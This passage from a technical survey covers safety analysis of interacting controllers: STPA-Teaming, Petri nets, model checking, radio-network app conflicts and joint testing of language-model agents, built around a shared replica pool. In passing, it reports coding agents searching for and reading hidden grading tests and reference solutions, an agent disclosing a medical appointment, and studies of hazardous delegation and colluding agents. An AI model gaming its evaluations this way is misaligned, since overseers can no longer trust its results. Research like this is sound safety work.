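- **Transfer:** Control passes badly from one controller to another. The operator takes over from the scaling agent, and for a minute either both of them restore replicas or neither does.
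- **Mismatch:** Authority and responsibility lie with different controllers. The cost agent may remove replicas, but the operator has to answer for an outage.

The responsible person can respond to a mismatch by monitoring the agent, but Neogi and colleagues describe a simulation at Pennsylvania State University that shows the limits of monitoring. It modelled a day of drone deliveries with five electric vehicles and 60 flights. One vehicle's battery was deteriorating and would eventually leave it without enough energy to finish a flight. No form of monitoring detected the fault perfectly. Accuracy depended on who had which information and when they checked, and monitoring added to the workload. An operator with a dashboard is therefore only a partial safeguard against the cost agent.

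### Growth of the table and Kopeikin's abstraction

Let *N* be the number of controllers, since *n* already counts replicas, and let *m* be the number of yes-or-no commands that each controller has. Together they make *Nm* separate choices, which gives 2ᴺᵐ combinations:

| Controllers (*N*) | Commands each (*m*) | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 4,096 |
| 4 | 4 | 65,536 |
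| 10 | 4 | About 1.1 trillion |

At one minute per row, an analyst would need about 68 hours for three agents with four commands each. Many rows would take longer because they are unsafe in several contexts, and the timing table would take additional time.

Kopeikin manages this growth with an algorithm that groups combinations at a more abstract level and automates part of the search. Neogi and colleagues describe the work as enumerating, refining, pruning and prioritising sets of commands. In a much simplified version of the algorithm, the analyst first asks only whether at least one of three agents gives each of four commands, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 cases to consider instead of 4,096.

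Each "yes" covers seven possibilities, because the command could come from any one of the three agents, any two, or all three. The row with a "yes" for all four commands therefore covers 7⁴ = 2,401 detailed combinations. If the analyst can show that the row is safe in every context, they can discard all 2,401. If the row is unsafe, a program can expand it into detailed rows for closer study.

The same simplification can hide the conflict that the analyst is looking for. Suppose all three agents can remove replicas. The row "At least one agent removes a replica when three are serving" covers seven combinations, and in four of them two or three agents remove a replica. An analyst might judge the row safe because a single removal leaves two replicas, but pruning it would also discard those four combinations.

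A better abstraction for H-1 would count the removals without recording which agents made them. It would preserve the double removal but could still hide a failed handover, because finding one requires knowing which agent was in charge. The analyst therefore needs an abstraction that keeps whatever the hazard depends on. Neogi and colleagues note that refining the combinations with the nine dynamics exposes unsafe ones that the abstraction would otherwise hide.

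### From combinations to causes

After finding an unsafe combination, the analyst has to explain how it could occur. Kopeikin and colleagues divide this into four steps. For the double removal, they could go as follows:

1. **Reason about how the controllers might produce the combination.** Each agent decides that it is safe to remove a replica.
2. **Identify causes inside each controller.** The cost agent's rule mentions only the count, and its language model takes 20 seconds to act on a reading.
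3. **Identify causes in the collaboration.** The analyst goes through the nine dynamics and considers how each could contribute.
4. **Identify other causes.** The cloud provider holds a command in a queue until another removal is under way.

The third step is the main addition to STPA. Under dynamic membership, for instance, the analyst might consider what happens when the company adds an agent that installs updates. This agent could shut down a machine directly, without sending a removal command to the pool. The check in DC-1, which refuses a removal that would leave fewer than two replicas serving, would then never receive the request. The scenario leads to another constraint:

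- **DC-2:** Every controller that can take a replica out of service, including the operator and any agent added later, must do so through the check in DC-1.

Lateral coordination raises a different problem, because a remedy for an overlap can create a gap. Suppose each agent announces a planned removal and gives way if it receives an announcement from the other. If both announce at the same moment, both give way. If they keep doing so, a replica with wrong data could stay in service, which is H-2.

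The analyst can trace each scenario back to a design decision, such as letting both agents remove replicas. Kopeikin's thesis extends these links from hazards through to tests, so engineers who later change who has authority can find which parts of the analysis to repeat. But the nine dynamics do not generate the scenarios automatically. Neogi and colleagues report that analysts still rely on heuristics for this step, and that a template expressing the causal relationships in the system model would help.

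### Aircraft case studies

Kopeikin applied STPA-Teaming to teams in which the pilot of a crewed aircraft shares mission tasks with uncrewed aircraft. He found causal factors that were absent from an earlier hazard analysis. Because both analyses examined the same system, this is the most direct evidence that the extra steps in STPA-Teaming can identify additional causal factors.

Kopeikin developed the method, carried out the new analysis and compared it with the old one, so the comparison was not blind. In his summary, he reports only that the new analysis contained factors the old one lacked. A full comparison would also count the factors that only the old analysis contained, and would give both analysts the same time and information. No operational record was available to confirm the findings, since Kopeikin and colleagues listed this kind of teaming in 2023 among concepts not yet in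 service. Neogi and colleagues treat the result favourably, but Natasha Neogi helped to develop the framework.

*System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System* (Bishop, 2024), another MIT thesis that Leveson supervised, applies STPA-Teaming to aircraft that exchange data by laser. Each aircraft must point its laser precisely at the other and keep a clear line of sight while both are moving, so poor coordination can break the link. Bishop used basic STPA together with STPA-Teaming and identified scenarios that involved failed components, unsafe control within one controller and poor coordination between several.

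Bishop's work shows that someone other than Kopeikin could use the method, but it does not show that someone outside the research group could. The communication system was an early concept, so Bishop had no operating history and could not confirm the scenarios in flight. Her results were recommendations for the design. Bishop argues that older methods would probably miss causes related to coordination, but the case study demonstrates the newer methods without testing them against the older ones.

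### Teams of agents that change after the analysis

The case studies come from cars and aircraft, where engineers usually set the available commands before operation. Language-model agents can gain tools, start other agents or take on new roles at any time. STPA-Teaming has terms for much of this, including ad hoc roles and dynamic membership. For example, a supervising agent that starts five sub-agents for one task changes both the membership and the hierarchy of its team.

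Even after naming these changes, the analyst still needs a list of controllers and commands to fill in the combination table. Three agents with four commands each produce 4,096 combinations. Giving one agent a fifth command doubles the number to 8,192, while adding a fourth agent with four commands instead raises it to 65,536. Placke's comparison would be quicker to update because the analyst would check only the new agent's table against the existing ones, but would still have to find the contexts in which the new commands are unsafe.

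Defining commands by their effects can keep the list short. An agent with access to a command line could take a replica out of service by shutting down the machine, blocking its network connection or filling its disk. A table of named tools might include only the first, while "any action that lowers *n*" covers all three. Enforcing a constraint on such actions is harder, because the check has to recognise an action's effect in advance. The company could instead block every command that the analysts have not examined, which would keep the analysis valid for longer but remove some of the flexibility that companies want from language-model agents.

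The analyst could also treat changes to the team as commands. Diemert and Weber's analyses of self-adaptive software include the component that chooses new settings, so a flawed adaptation can appear as an unsafe control action. For the replica pool, one entry might be "The operator gives the reporting agent the command to restore replicas when a replica under repair holds wrong data [H-2]". The table would then cover the decision to expand an agent's powers, though it could not list every later use of them.

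The Norwegian findings about authority may apply well to language-model agents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made a similar mistake about the mailing list in the AI Village. Labels that distinguish orders from information could help in both settings, but they would be less reliable for language-model agents, which receive the label as text and may still misread it. A check outside the agent would therefore also have to block unauthorised commands.

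The analysis should also include any person who approves agents' commands. Kopeikin and colleagues cite an earlier STPA study of a drone fleet in which software proposes a plan and an operator approves it. If the software revises the plan too often, the operator is constantly reviewing new versions and may approve one that no longer serves the mission. An engineer overseeing agents that rewrite their plans after every tool result could face the same problem.

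An analyst can establish without running either agent that two removals are unsafe together. However, estimating how often a particular warning would prevent a double removal requires trials with the actual models and prompts, because a language model's responses vary between runs. Stensrud and colleagues list task reassignment during operation and the use of STPA-Coordination outside aviation among the subjects that still need research.

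## Formal models and simulation of the shared resource

Placke's comparison and Kopeikin's tables leave the analyst to judge what happens when commands combine, whereas a formal model lets the analyst calculate it. The model lists the possible states of the shared resource and its controllers, and the steps that lead from one state to another. An analyst can work through a very small model by hand, but a larger one requires a program.

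### Six orders of checking and acting

In the replica example, the cost agent and the maintenance agent each take two steps. They check how many replicas are serving, then act on the result. Each agent's check has to come before its own act, which leaves six possible orders:

| First | Second | Third | Fourth | *n* at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost checks | Cost acts | Maintenance checks | Maintenance acts | 2 |
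| Cost checks | Maintenance checks | Cost acts | Maintenance acts | 1 |
| Cost checks | Maintenance checks | Maintenance acts | Cost acts | 1 |
| Maintenance checks | Cost checks | Cost acts | Maintenance acts | 1 |
| Maintenance checks | Cost checks | Maintenance acts | Cost acts | 1 |
| Maintenance checks | Maintenance acts | Cost checks | Cost acts | 2 |

In the first and last orders, one agent finishes before the other checks. The second agent then reads two replicas and leaves the pool alone. In the other four orders, both agents read three and each removes a replica. The six orders are not equally likely, so both agents remove a replica in only about 1.1% of hours.

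If each agent reserves the pool, checks it and acts before any other agent can check, then checking and acting become a single step. Only two orders remain, since either the cost agent or the maintenance agent goes first, and both orders leave two replicas serving.

That result depends on what "act" includes. In an overlapping removal, the replica keeps serving for a while after the agent sends its command. If the reservation ends when the agent sends the command, each agent has two steps again, and four of the six possible orders leave one replica. Holding the reservation until the removal finishes again allows only the two safe orders.

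### Wait-for graphs

In a wait-for graph, each controller is a node, with an arrow to any controller that holds something it is waiting for. In the earlier deadlock, the cost and maintenance agents each hold a replica that the other needs, so the two arrows form a loop and neither agent can proceed. A loop proves a deadlock only if nothing else can substitute for the resources being held. If either agent could use a third replica instead, the wait might still end.

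A wait-for graph describes one moment, but someone analyzing a design has to consider every moment. They can use a related graph whose nodes are the resources, with an arrow from A to B if any agent ever requests B while holding A. If this graph has no loop, the agents cannot deadlock over these resources, whatever the timing. In the Dining Philosophers problem, the arrows between the five forks form a loop if everyone takes the left fork first. If one philosopher takes the right fork first instead, one arrow reverses and the loop is broken.

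The seating rule that Hasan and BusiReddyGari added to their prompt breaks the ring in this way. But the graph rules out deadlock only if every agent follows the rule. A prompt cannot ensure that, but software could, by granting forks only in the right order. Neither graph would reveal the double removal, because no agent waits for anything in that case.

### Petri nets

A Petri net can represent resources that controllers take and return. Its places, drawn as circles, hold tokens, and its transitions, drawn as boxes, move them. A transition can fire only when its input places hold enough tokens. When it fires, it removes those tokens and puts new ones in its output places.

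For the replica pool, a place called "serving" starts with three tokens, one for each replica. When the cost agent checks the pool, its transition takes all three tokens, puts them back, and adds a token to a place called "cost agent cleared". When the agent acts, another transition removes that clearance token and moves one token from "serving" to "out of service". The maintenance agent has matching transitions. Because each check puts the three tokens back, both agents can be cleared before either acts. If both then act, only one token remains in "serving".

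The reserved step replaces these transitions with one for each agent. Each new transition takes three tokens from "serving", returns two and moves the third to "out of service". After one agent's transition fires, only two tokens are left in "serving", so the other agent's transition cannot fire.

### Haulers at a quarry

*A State-based Extension to STPA for Safety-Critical System-of-Systems* (Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat, 2019) adds Petri nets to an STPA of automated vehicles at a quarry. A central program, fleet control, assigned missions to eight driverless haulers that carried crushed rock. An operator could take over any hauler by remote control, for example to bring it in for repair. The operator sent a request, and fleet control either rejected it or commanded the hauler to switch modes. The operator could later hand the hauler back.

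STPA identified 15 unsafe control actions in a simplified version of this handover. In one, fleet control commands a hauler to accept remote control during normal work, and the machine may then move with nobody in charge. The researchers judged a late request from the operator harmless because it would at worst frustrate the operator.

They drew separate nets for the hauler, the remote control and fleet control, and connected them. They adjusted the numbers of tokens until the normal handover worked, then simulated different communication delays. One result was a deadlock in which a single hauler had tokens in both "autonomous" and "remote". A real hauler could not be in both modes, so the researchers looked for a real problem behind the result. They found that an operator might hand a hauler back by mistake and immediately ask for it again, when fleet control could already have ordered the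 hauler to switch to autonomous mode. The overlapping requests could leave the hauler in the wrong mode even if no message was faulty. Baumgart and colleagues suggest confirming critical messages and adding safe states.

Baumgart and colleagues attribute the gap to the way analysts using STPA examine one command at a time. That describes the third step fairly, but they devote very little of the paper to the fourth, in which an analyst looks for causes such as delay. In STPA-Teaming, which came later, the analyst also examines transfers of authority. The study therefore shows that the nets exposed a problem this particular STPA had missed, but it does not show that STPA could never find it. Baumgart and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to argue that a net is correct, and that adjusting it by hand may introduce errors. They do not report reproducing the problem on a hauler.

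*1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, Baumgart and Punnekkat's guidance based on the same case, lists three problems that call for a state model: controllers that disagree about the system's state, deadlocks in communication, and safe states that the system cannot reach. The replica pool has the third problem on a quiet night after a double removal.

### Model checking

The quarry simulations followed some of the paths through the net. A model checker is a program that explores every state the model can reach. If it finds a state that violates a stated property, it returns a counterexample, which is the sequence of steps that leads to that state.

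In the model of the double removal, each agent has four states: it has not checked, has read a count of three, has removed a replica, or has decided to leave the pool alone. Two agents have 16 combinations of these states, of which 11 are reachable, and only one of the 11 has *n* = 1. Checking combinations of states takes much less work than checking every order of steps. Ten such agents could take their steps in about 2.4 quadrillion orders, but they have at most 4¹⁰ combinations of states, or about a million.

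Analysts often write the properties in linear temporal logic, where G means "always" and F means "eventually". Three properties of the replica pool are:

- **H-1 never occurs:** G(*n* ≥ 2)
- **The pool recovers, as SC-2 requires:** G(*n* < 2 → F(*n* ≥ 2))
- **UCA-2 never occurs:** G(*n* ≤ 2 → ¬remove)

The last formula follows a pattern that Petzold and von Hanxleden (2024), in *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models*, use to translate unsafe control actions automatically. Automatic translation saves work and covers every entry the analyst wrote, but it cannot supply missing ones. For example, the formula for UCA-2 holds throughout an overlapping removal, even though the pool falls to one. Checking the hazard directly, with G(*n* ≥ 2), reveals the conflict even if nobody thought of UCA-3.

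A formula can also fail to express what the analyst meant. Petzold and von Hanxleden show that an earlier rule for commands given "too late" rejected some controllers that were on time. The rule counted a controller as late if it gave the command immediately but did not repeat it while the context lasted. Their own method can also generate a model of a safe controller from the formulas, but it assumes that the requirements do not contradict each other and that the controller sends one command at a time. An analyst would therefore first have to resolve conflicts such as those in the maintenance agent's context table.

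### Conflicting rules in smart homes

Smart homes have a similar problem on a small scale, because residents install apps from different developers that control the same lights, locks and heating. *Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes* (2018) describes a check that runs whenever someone installs or changes an app. It first finds pairs of rules whose actions interfere, then uses a constraint solver to determine whether the conditions of both rules can hold at the same time. For example, if one rule opens a window when the room is above 25 degrees and another closes it when it rains, the solver would report a conflict, because the room can be that warm while it is raining.

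The cost agent's condition is that three replicas are serving, and the scaling agent's is that each replica handles more than 80 requests per second. Both hold when the total load on the three replicas exceeds 240 requests per second. But the loop described earlier occurred at 180, because the scaling agent's condition became true only after the cost agent had removed a replica. To find this loop, the analyst has to check whether one rule's action can trigger another rule.

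TAPInspector, a tool covered in *A Survey on Conflict Detection in IoT-based Smart Homes* (2023), includes this kind of interaction in its analysis. It extracts the rules from the apps, builds a simplified model of them and runs a model checker on that model. IoTCheck, also in the survey, applies model checking to pairs of apps.

A model checker may fail to finish even when it checks only two apps. *Stateful Dynamic Partial Order Reduction for Model Checking Event-Driven Applications* (2021) reports that IoTCheck did not finish on 412 of 1,438 pairs of apps that interact through a device, or about 29%. When the researchers ran longer checks themselves, the model checker usually ran out of memory. They tried to shorten the search with partial order reduction, which skips orders that differ only in ways that cannot affect the result. In the replica example, it makes no difference which agent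 reads the count first if both read it before either acts, so the six orders reduce to four. Swapping a reading and a removal can change the result, so the method shortens the search least where controllers change the same things. The researchers found that many smart-home apps do this constantly.

### Simulation and guided search

When a model has too many states to explore, an analyst can simulate a sample of its behaviour. For the replica pool, about 270 simulated hours give a 95% chance of at least one collision. A computer can simulate those hours quickly, but conflicts that need several rare conditions at once could take far longer to appear, so a run without any conflict is only weak evidence that none can occur.

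A guided search makes better use of the runs. The analyst defines a score for how close each run came to a failure, and the program keeps changing the runs that came closest. For the replicas, the score could be the time between one agent's removal and the other's next check. The search would then shift the checks towards each other until they overlapped.

Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, applied this idea to self-driving cars, whose features can interfere with one another even when each works correctly on its own. Their program, FITEST, scored tests on how much of the software they exercised and on new measures designed to expose interactions between features. On two versions of an industrial self-driving system, it found more than twice as many interaction failures as searches guided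 by either of two standard kinds of score. The choice of scores therefore matters a great deal, and someone has to suspect interactions before writing a score for them.

Research on conflicts between whole vehicles is less developed. According to *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), most methods still test one vehicle at a time. The paper proposes searches with several non-cooperating vehicles to find collisions that single-vehicle tests miss.

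### Control apps in radio networks

Some of the most detailed experiments on predicting conflicts before deployment come from mobile phone networks. In an open radio access network (O-RAN), the operator can install control programs from different suppliers, called xApps, which adjust the base stations as often as every 10 milliseconds. In *PACIFISTA*, Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) ran one app that maximised data speeds alongside another that saved energy. The share of radio spectrum the apps assigned swung back and forth, much as the replica count does between the cost and scaling agents. Speeds fell to about half of what the speed-maximising app achieved alone, and the network used more spectrum than it did under the energy-saving app alone.

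Their framework, PACIFISTA, looks for such conflicts in four steps:

1. It draws a graph from each app to the settings it controls, and from those settings to the measures of performance they affect. A setting or measure that two apps can influence is a potential conflict.
2. It runs each app in a test environment and records how often the app chooses each value and how the network performs.
3. It compares the records of each pair of apps and gives the pair a severity score from 0 to 1.
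4. It admits apps in order of priority, and leaves out any whose score with an app already admitted exceeds a limit set by the operator.

The researchers tested eight apps on an emulated network with one base station and six users. Three of the apps used reinforcement learning, and five chose their settings at random around different averages. Video and other heavy traffic lost 16% of its data speed under a pair of apps with a severity of 0.21, and 32% under a pair with a severity of 0.59. A severity limit of 0.25 would have admitted the first pair and blocked the second. The harm also depended on whose service the operator considered. In the first pair, the app that slowed heavy traffic gave more spectrum to traffic that needs quick responses, and cut that traffic's queue by 84%.

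The score ranks these pairs sensibly, but Brach del Prever and colleagues leave predicting the size of the loss to later work. The score also has a more basic problem with agents like those in the replica example. It measures how differently two apps behave, but the cost and maintenance agents follow the same rule on the same count, so their records would look almost identical and their severity score would be close to zero. The graph in the first step would still flag them, because both can change the pool.

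An analyst can sometimes find a conflict by adding up resource shares, without exploring any states. *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN* (2026) points out that an app whose allocations always total 100% or less cannot overdraw the spectrum by itself. The researchers created a conflict by having a second app guarantee three groups of users minimum shares that added up to more than the whole budget.

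Most conflicts need more than a sum, and suppliers rarely test their apps together. Fang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *ZODIAC*, try to predict conflicts from recordings of each app running without the other. They write the next state of the network as

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*₀ + *f*_A + *f*_B + *f*_AB + noise

where *f*₀ is what happens under default settings, *f*_A and *f*_B are the effects of each app alone, and *f*_AB is the extra effect of both acting together. They prove that no amount of separate data can determine *f*_AB, because it is zero in every separate recording. The replica pool illustrates this. When either agent runs alone, three replicas become two. The recordings would be the same whether the pool accepted a second removal or refused it.

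ZODIAC gets around this by assuming that *f*_AB is limited in size, and by taking a definition of conflict from the analyst. It learns a model of each app and of the network, then searches for starting conditions and user movements that would produce the worst conflict. It penalises cases where its models are uncertain, since an apparent conflict there may be an error. Fang and colleagues then replayed the 20 most severe predictions in a simulator with both apps running:

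| Type of conflict | Confirmed for ZODIAC | Best other guided search | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both apps control the same setting | 91.0% | 85.5% | 11.5% |
| Different settings affect the same service | 82.5% | 77.5% | 12.0% |
| Joint actions break a power limit that each app respects alone | 78.0% | 71.0% | 7.5% |
| Same setting, in a more realistic simulator | 75.0% | 68.5% | 5.5% |

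ZODIAC beat the other guided search by 5 to 7 percentage points, which is far below the "over 20%" in the paper's abstract and smaller than the other search's variation between runs. Both searches did many times better than chance using only separate recordings, a larger result than ZODIAC's lead. Each test involved just two apps, and the researchers had tuned the definitions of conflict so that random search would succeed about 10% of the time.

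The contrast with random search matters because running several apps together does not guarantee that their conflicts will appear, as *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) notes. Other tools learn the graph of apps and settings from data. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) describes one, GRAPHICA, that predicts the type of conflict and the app responsible. All these predictions are limited by the quality of the offline profiles and learned graphs they use, as *Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN* (2026) emphasises. For language-model agents, a profile would also go out of date whenever the model, the prompt or the tools changed.

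### What a proof covers

A model can reveal a danger if it includes one harmful path that the agents could really take. Proving that no such path exists is harder, because the model must include everything the agents might do. The proof that the reserved step is safe assumes that each agent obeys its rule, but a language-model agent might reserve the pool, read a count of two and remove a replica anyway.

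The analyst can avoid predicting the agent's choices by modelling an agent that may issue any command its tools allow, at any time and as often as it likes. Safety then has to come from the pool. Under DC-1, the pool accepts a removal only if *n* − *r* ≥ 3, where *r* counts the unfinished removals. At the start, *n* − *r* = 3. After that:

- Accepting a removal raises *r* by one, so *n* − *r* is still at least 2.
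- Finishing a removal lowers both *n* and *r* by one, so *n* − *r* does not change.
- Restoring a replica raises *n*, so *n* − *r* increases.

No step can take *n* − *r* below 2, and *r* is never negative, so *n* cannot fall below 2 either. This holds for any number of agents, regardless of which language model they use or how badly they reason.

The proof also rests on assumptions that the engineers have to make true. The check must be a single step, and every removal must pass through it (DC-2), so only the program guarding the pool should hold the credentials for shutting down a replica. Engineers can inspect a list of credentials much more easily than a language model's reasoning, but they have to recheck the list whenever an agent gains a tool. The proof does not cover crashes, because they lower *n* without changing *r*.

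Permissions are less useful when the danger lies in what an agent writes. The calendar agent that disclosed a medical appointment did so with an email tool it was allowed to use. In a model where the agent may send any text to anyone, the disclosure is always possible. To prove it impossible, the analyst would have to restrict the recipients, the text or the private information that reaches the agent.

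A proof also covers only the property that the analyst stated. Suppose the cost agent has taken replica A out of service, and replica B then develops wrong data. The maintenance agent asks to remove B, but *n* − *r* is 2, so the pool refuses. On a quiet night the scaling agent has no reason to restore A, and B continues to give users wrong data, which is hazard H-2. DC-1 has worked as proved, so to find this problem the analyst would have to use the model checker to test a second property, that a replica with wrong data always leaves service eventually.

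## Testing agents singly and together

The proof for DC-1 treats the agents as unpredictable and relies on the pool for safety. Engineers have to run a particular agent to learn how it behaves. They usually begin by testing one agent at a time, because such tests are easy to run and interpret.

### What a component-level test establishes

A component-level test runs one agent while the others are absent, fixed or simulated by a script. To test the cost agent, engineers might give it a test pool with three replicas serving and check that it removes one, then give it a pool with two and check that it removes none. Passing both cases 1,000 times would be good evidence that the agent follows its rule, and the maintenance agent would pass the same tests.

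These results hold for conditions like those in the test. In the test pool, the count changes only when the agent under test changes it, so the count it read is still correct when it acts. The engineers may never have written down this assumption, because it follows from leaving the other agents out. Running the test more times would strengthen the evidence about the agent but would not test the assumption. A script that imitates the maintenance agent would help only if it removed a replica in the seconds between the cost agent reading the count and removing a replica, and someone who writes such a script probably already suspects the conflict.

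Bisconti and colleagues call safety controls on single models "pointwise", meaning they govern how one model responds to one input. Part of their definition of emergent systemic risks is that evaluations of single models cannot reveal them. The double removal fits that part of the definition, although their paper is conceptual and they leave experiments to later work.

### Assume-guarantee reasoning

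Computer scientists who verify programs that run in parallel have a way to make such assumptions explicit. In assume-guarantee reasoning, which dates from the early 1980s, each component has an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee that holds as long as the assumption does. A common notation is

⟨*A*⟩ *M* ⟨*G*⟩

which means that component *M* guarantees *G* whenever its surroundings satisfy *A*. Results for two components combine if four conditions hold:

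1. ⟨*A*₁⟩ *M*₁ ⟨*G*₁⟩
2. ⟨*A*₂⟩ *M*₂ ⟨*G*₂⟩
3. *G*₁ implies *A*₂
4. *G*₂ implies *A*₁

The two components together then satisfy both guarantees. Component-level tests provide evidence for the first two conditions but not for the last two, which concern how the components fit together.

For the cost and maintenance agents, the statements could be:

| Agent | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Cost agent | No other controller removes a replica between this agent's reading and the end of its removal | It starts a removal only after reading a count of three |
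| Maintenance agent | The same | The same |

The cost agent's assumption is that the maintenance agent stays out of a particular interval. The maintenance agent's guarantee includes nothing about that interval, so conditions 3 and 4 both fail. An analyst can use a failed condition to decide where to look for hazards, but it does not prove that the combination is unsafe.

Designers can repair the mismatch in two ways. They can strengthen the guarantee so that each agent removes a replica only while it holds a reservation covering the reading and the whole removal. Each agent's guarantee then implies the other's assumption. Or they can have the pool enforce DC-1, so that the agents no longer need the assumption. Enforcement by the pool suits language-model agents better, because tests can only measure how often an agent keeps its guarantee. If ten agents each keep theirs in 99% of hours, and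 their lapses are independent, all ten keep them in only about 90% of hours.

The reasoning is circular, since each agent's good behaviour depends on the other's. It is sound for guarantees that something bad never happens, as long as neither agent can be the first to break its guarantee, but not for guarantees that something will eventually happen. For example, two agents might each hold a replica and guarantee to release it once the other has released its own. Both could keep this guarantee forever without releasing anything, so an analyst has to check for deadlock separately.

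Agents that work in ordinary language can also rely on unstated assumptions. In an experiment from *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), a study of teams of coding agents, each agent carried out one step of an eight-step calculation. All ten runs failed on whether to round after every step or once at the end. This choice concerned the handoff between agents, and no agent was responsible for it. Either convention would have seemed reasonable in a test of a single step.

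### How a joint test can miss the conflict

An interaction test runs the agents together on the resource they share. Unlike a model checker, it covers only the orders of events that happen to occur while it runs.

Suppose both agents are faster than in the original example and act five seconds after reading the count instead of 20. Three replicas serve at the start of each hour, and each agent checks the pool once at a random moment in the hour. The agents collide if they start within five seconds of each other. If *x* and *y* are their starting times in seconds, the chance of a collision in any one hour is

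P(|*x* − *y*| < 5) = 1 − (3,595 / 3,600)² ≈ 0.28%

A year has 8,760 hours, so the company can expect about 24 collisions a year. A test before deployment would probably not find one:

| Length of the joint test | Chance of seeing no collision |
|---|---|
| 10 hours | 97% |
| 100 hours | 76% |
| 1,000 hours (about six weeks) | 6% |

Testing either agent alone would never reveal a collision, no matter how long the test ran. With the original delay of 20 seconds, a ten-hour joint test would miss the conflict about 89% of the time. Faster agents collide less often, but the remaining collisions are harder to find.

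The test setup can also hide the conflict. If a script launches the cost agent every hour and the maintenance agent one minute later, the two will never collide. A test that records only the final count could also miss a collision, because the scaling agent might have restored a replica by then.

Engineers can run many copies of the system at once. With 100 copies, they can collect 1,000 hours of evidence in ten hours, though each copy still needs its own calls to the language model. Reid and colleagues warn that testing can become prohibitively expensive because the number of possible states grows combinatorially with the number of agents and the same starting state can lead to different outcomes. They advise starting in a sandbox with few agents and few permitted actions, then adding complexity as confidence in the controls grows.

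Even a long test may not give a stable result. In *When Agents Coordinate*, researchers repeated their measurements in another session. The results were almost identical for a task that passed from agent to agent, but not for a task distributed among the agents, even though the model and configuration were the same. The researchers also found that agents had searched for the hidden tests used to grade them, and had read those tests and the reference solution when they could access both. A high score in such a run would be weak evidence that the agents coordinated well.

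### A review of multi-agent security evaluations

When a joint test does fail, the interaction may not be the cause. If the pool falls to one replica, for example, the cost agent may simply have ignored its rule. In September 2026, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems built on language models. They distinguish four ways in which interaction can contribute to a failure:

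| Role of interaction | Result when testers remove the interaction | Replica example |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | The failure remains much the same | The cost agent ignores its rule and removes a replica when two are serving |
| Amplified | The failure is still possible, but less likely or less harmful | One agent writes a wrong count to a shared file, and others act on it |
| Composition-induced | The failure disappears | The double removal |
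| Structurally multi-agent | The question no longer makes sense | Two agents collude in a vote on which replica to remove |

The first three require a controlled comparison of the same task with and without the interaction. The deadlock experiments included a comparison of this kind, in which the agents first acted at the same time and then in turn. The fourth requires testers to keep the group together and vary the relationship they are studying.

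Yang and colleagues audited the 44 works whose main contribution was an evaluation. Of these, 42 test an attack or a failure, and 16 of those also test a defence. The other two measure privacy without an explicit attacker. The most common subjects include malicious group members, messages between agents and corrupted group decisions.

Few of these evaluations isolate the effect of interaction. Of the 21 works the audit found on inherited or amplified failures, only six compare the group with a single agent. Of the 36 on effects with no meaningful single-agent version, only 12 vary the relationship in question. The other works show that an attack succeeds under the conditions tested, but not whether interaction made a difference.

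Comparing agents tested singly and together is difficult partly because changing a system's architecture usually alters several things at once, such as who communicates with whom, what they share and who can monitor them. Some properties, such as collusion, have no single-agent version to use as a baseline. Security evaluations may also lack a control condition because they can achieve their aim without one, since a successful attack is a problem whatever its cause.

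The measurements make diagnosis even harder. The most common is the attack success rate, which 13 of the works calculate themselves. They define it differently. One may count successes per message and another per run, so a rate of 60% in one work is not comparable with 60% in another. Twenty works record full traces of what the agents did, but only one of these reports an explicit graph of which events depended on which.

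*Delegated Misalignment* (2026) shows the value of a single-agent baseline. The researchers gave 49 hazardous tasks to six models, each working alone, before testing delegation from one agent to another. Even the most cautious model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused only 29. Without that baseline, a reader might blame delegation for harmful behaviour that a model already showed on its own. In the delegation runs, both agents normally used the same model, so a difference in capability could not explain a change in behaviour.

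For the replica pool, the obvious control would be to cut off messages between the agents. One evaluation in the audit, MESA, removes communication links in this way. But the cost and maintenance agents exchange no messages, so cutting them off would change nothing. What testers need to remove is the shared resource:

| Test run | Replicas left serving |
|---|---|
| Each agent has its own pool of three, and both start within five seconds | 2 in each pool |
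| Both agents share one pool and start within five seconds | 1 |
| Both agents share one pool and start ten minutes apart | 2 |

The models, prompts and tasks are the same in every run. Comparing the first two runs shows the effect of sharing, and comparing the last two shows the effect of timing.

The audit covers security research, most of which assumes an attacker, but the double removal can happen without one. In 42 of the 44 works, the evaluations also cover only teams whose members stay the same from beginning to end.

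### Coding agents alone and together

Experiments on software development provide some of the clearest comparisons between the same model alone and in a group. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Each task consists of two features for the same codebase. A single agent implements both features in one condition, while in the other, two agents implement one each and can message each other at any time. The researchers had written a joint solution for every set of features, so they knew the features were compatible.

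Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent working alone. Sending messages to each other reduced conflicting edits but did not raise the success rate. The agents often sent vague or late messages, broke commitments and misjudged what their partner would do.

In CooperBench, each agent knew it had a partner. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) covers agents that may not know about each other, as when two developers each assign work to their own agent. This is closer to the replica example. The paper's benchmark, ParallACT, has 155 pairs of requests. In 85 pairs, the two requests need changes to the same code that are incompatible with each other, although a joint solution exists. In the other 70, the code for the two requests has to follow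 the same interface.

The results for Claude Opus 4.8, which the researchers ran on 85 of the 155 pairs, were:

| Condition | Success when requests compete for the same code | Success when code must share an interface |
|---|---|---|
| One agent receives both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents work at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents know of each other but cannot communicate | 26% | 60% |
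| Two agents exchange messages through a shared file | 20% | 63% |
| Two agents work in turn on the same code | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents exchange messages and see both requests | 56% | 83% |

Six other combinations of models and agent software showed a similar gap on competing requests, with average success falling from 60% to 19%.

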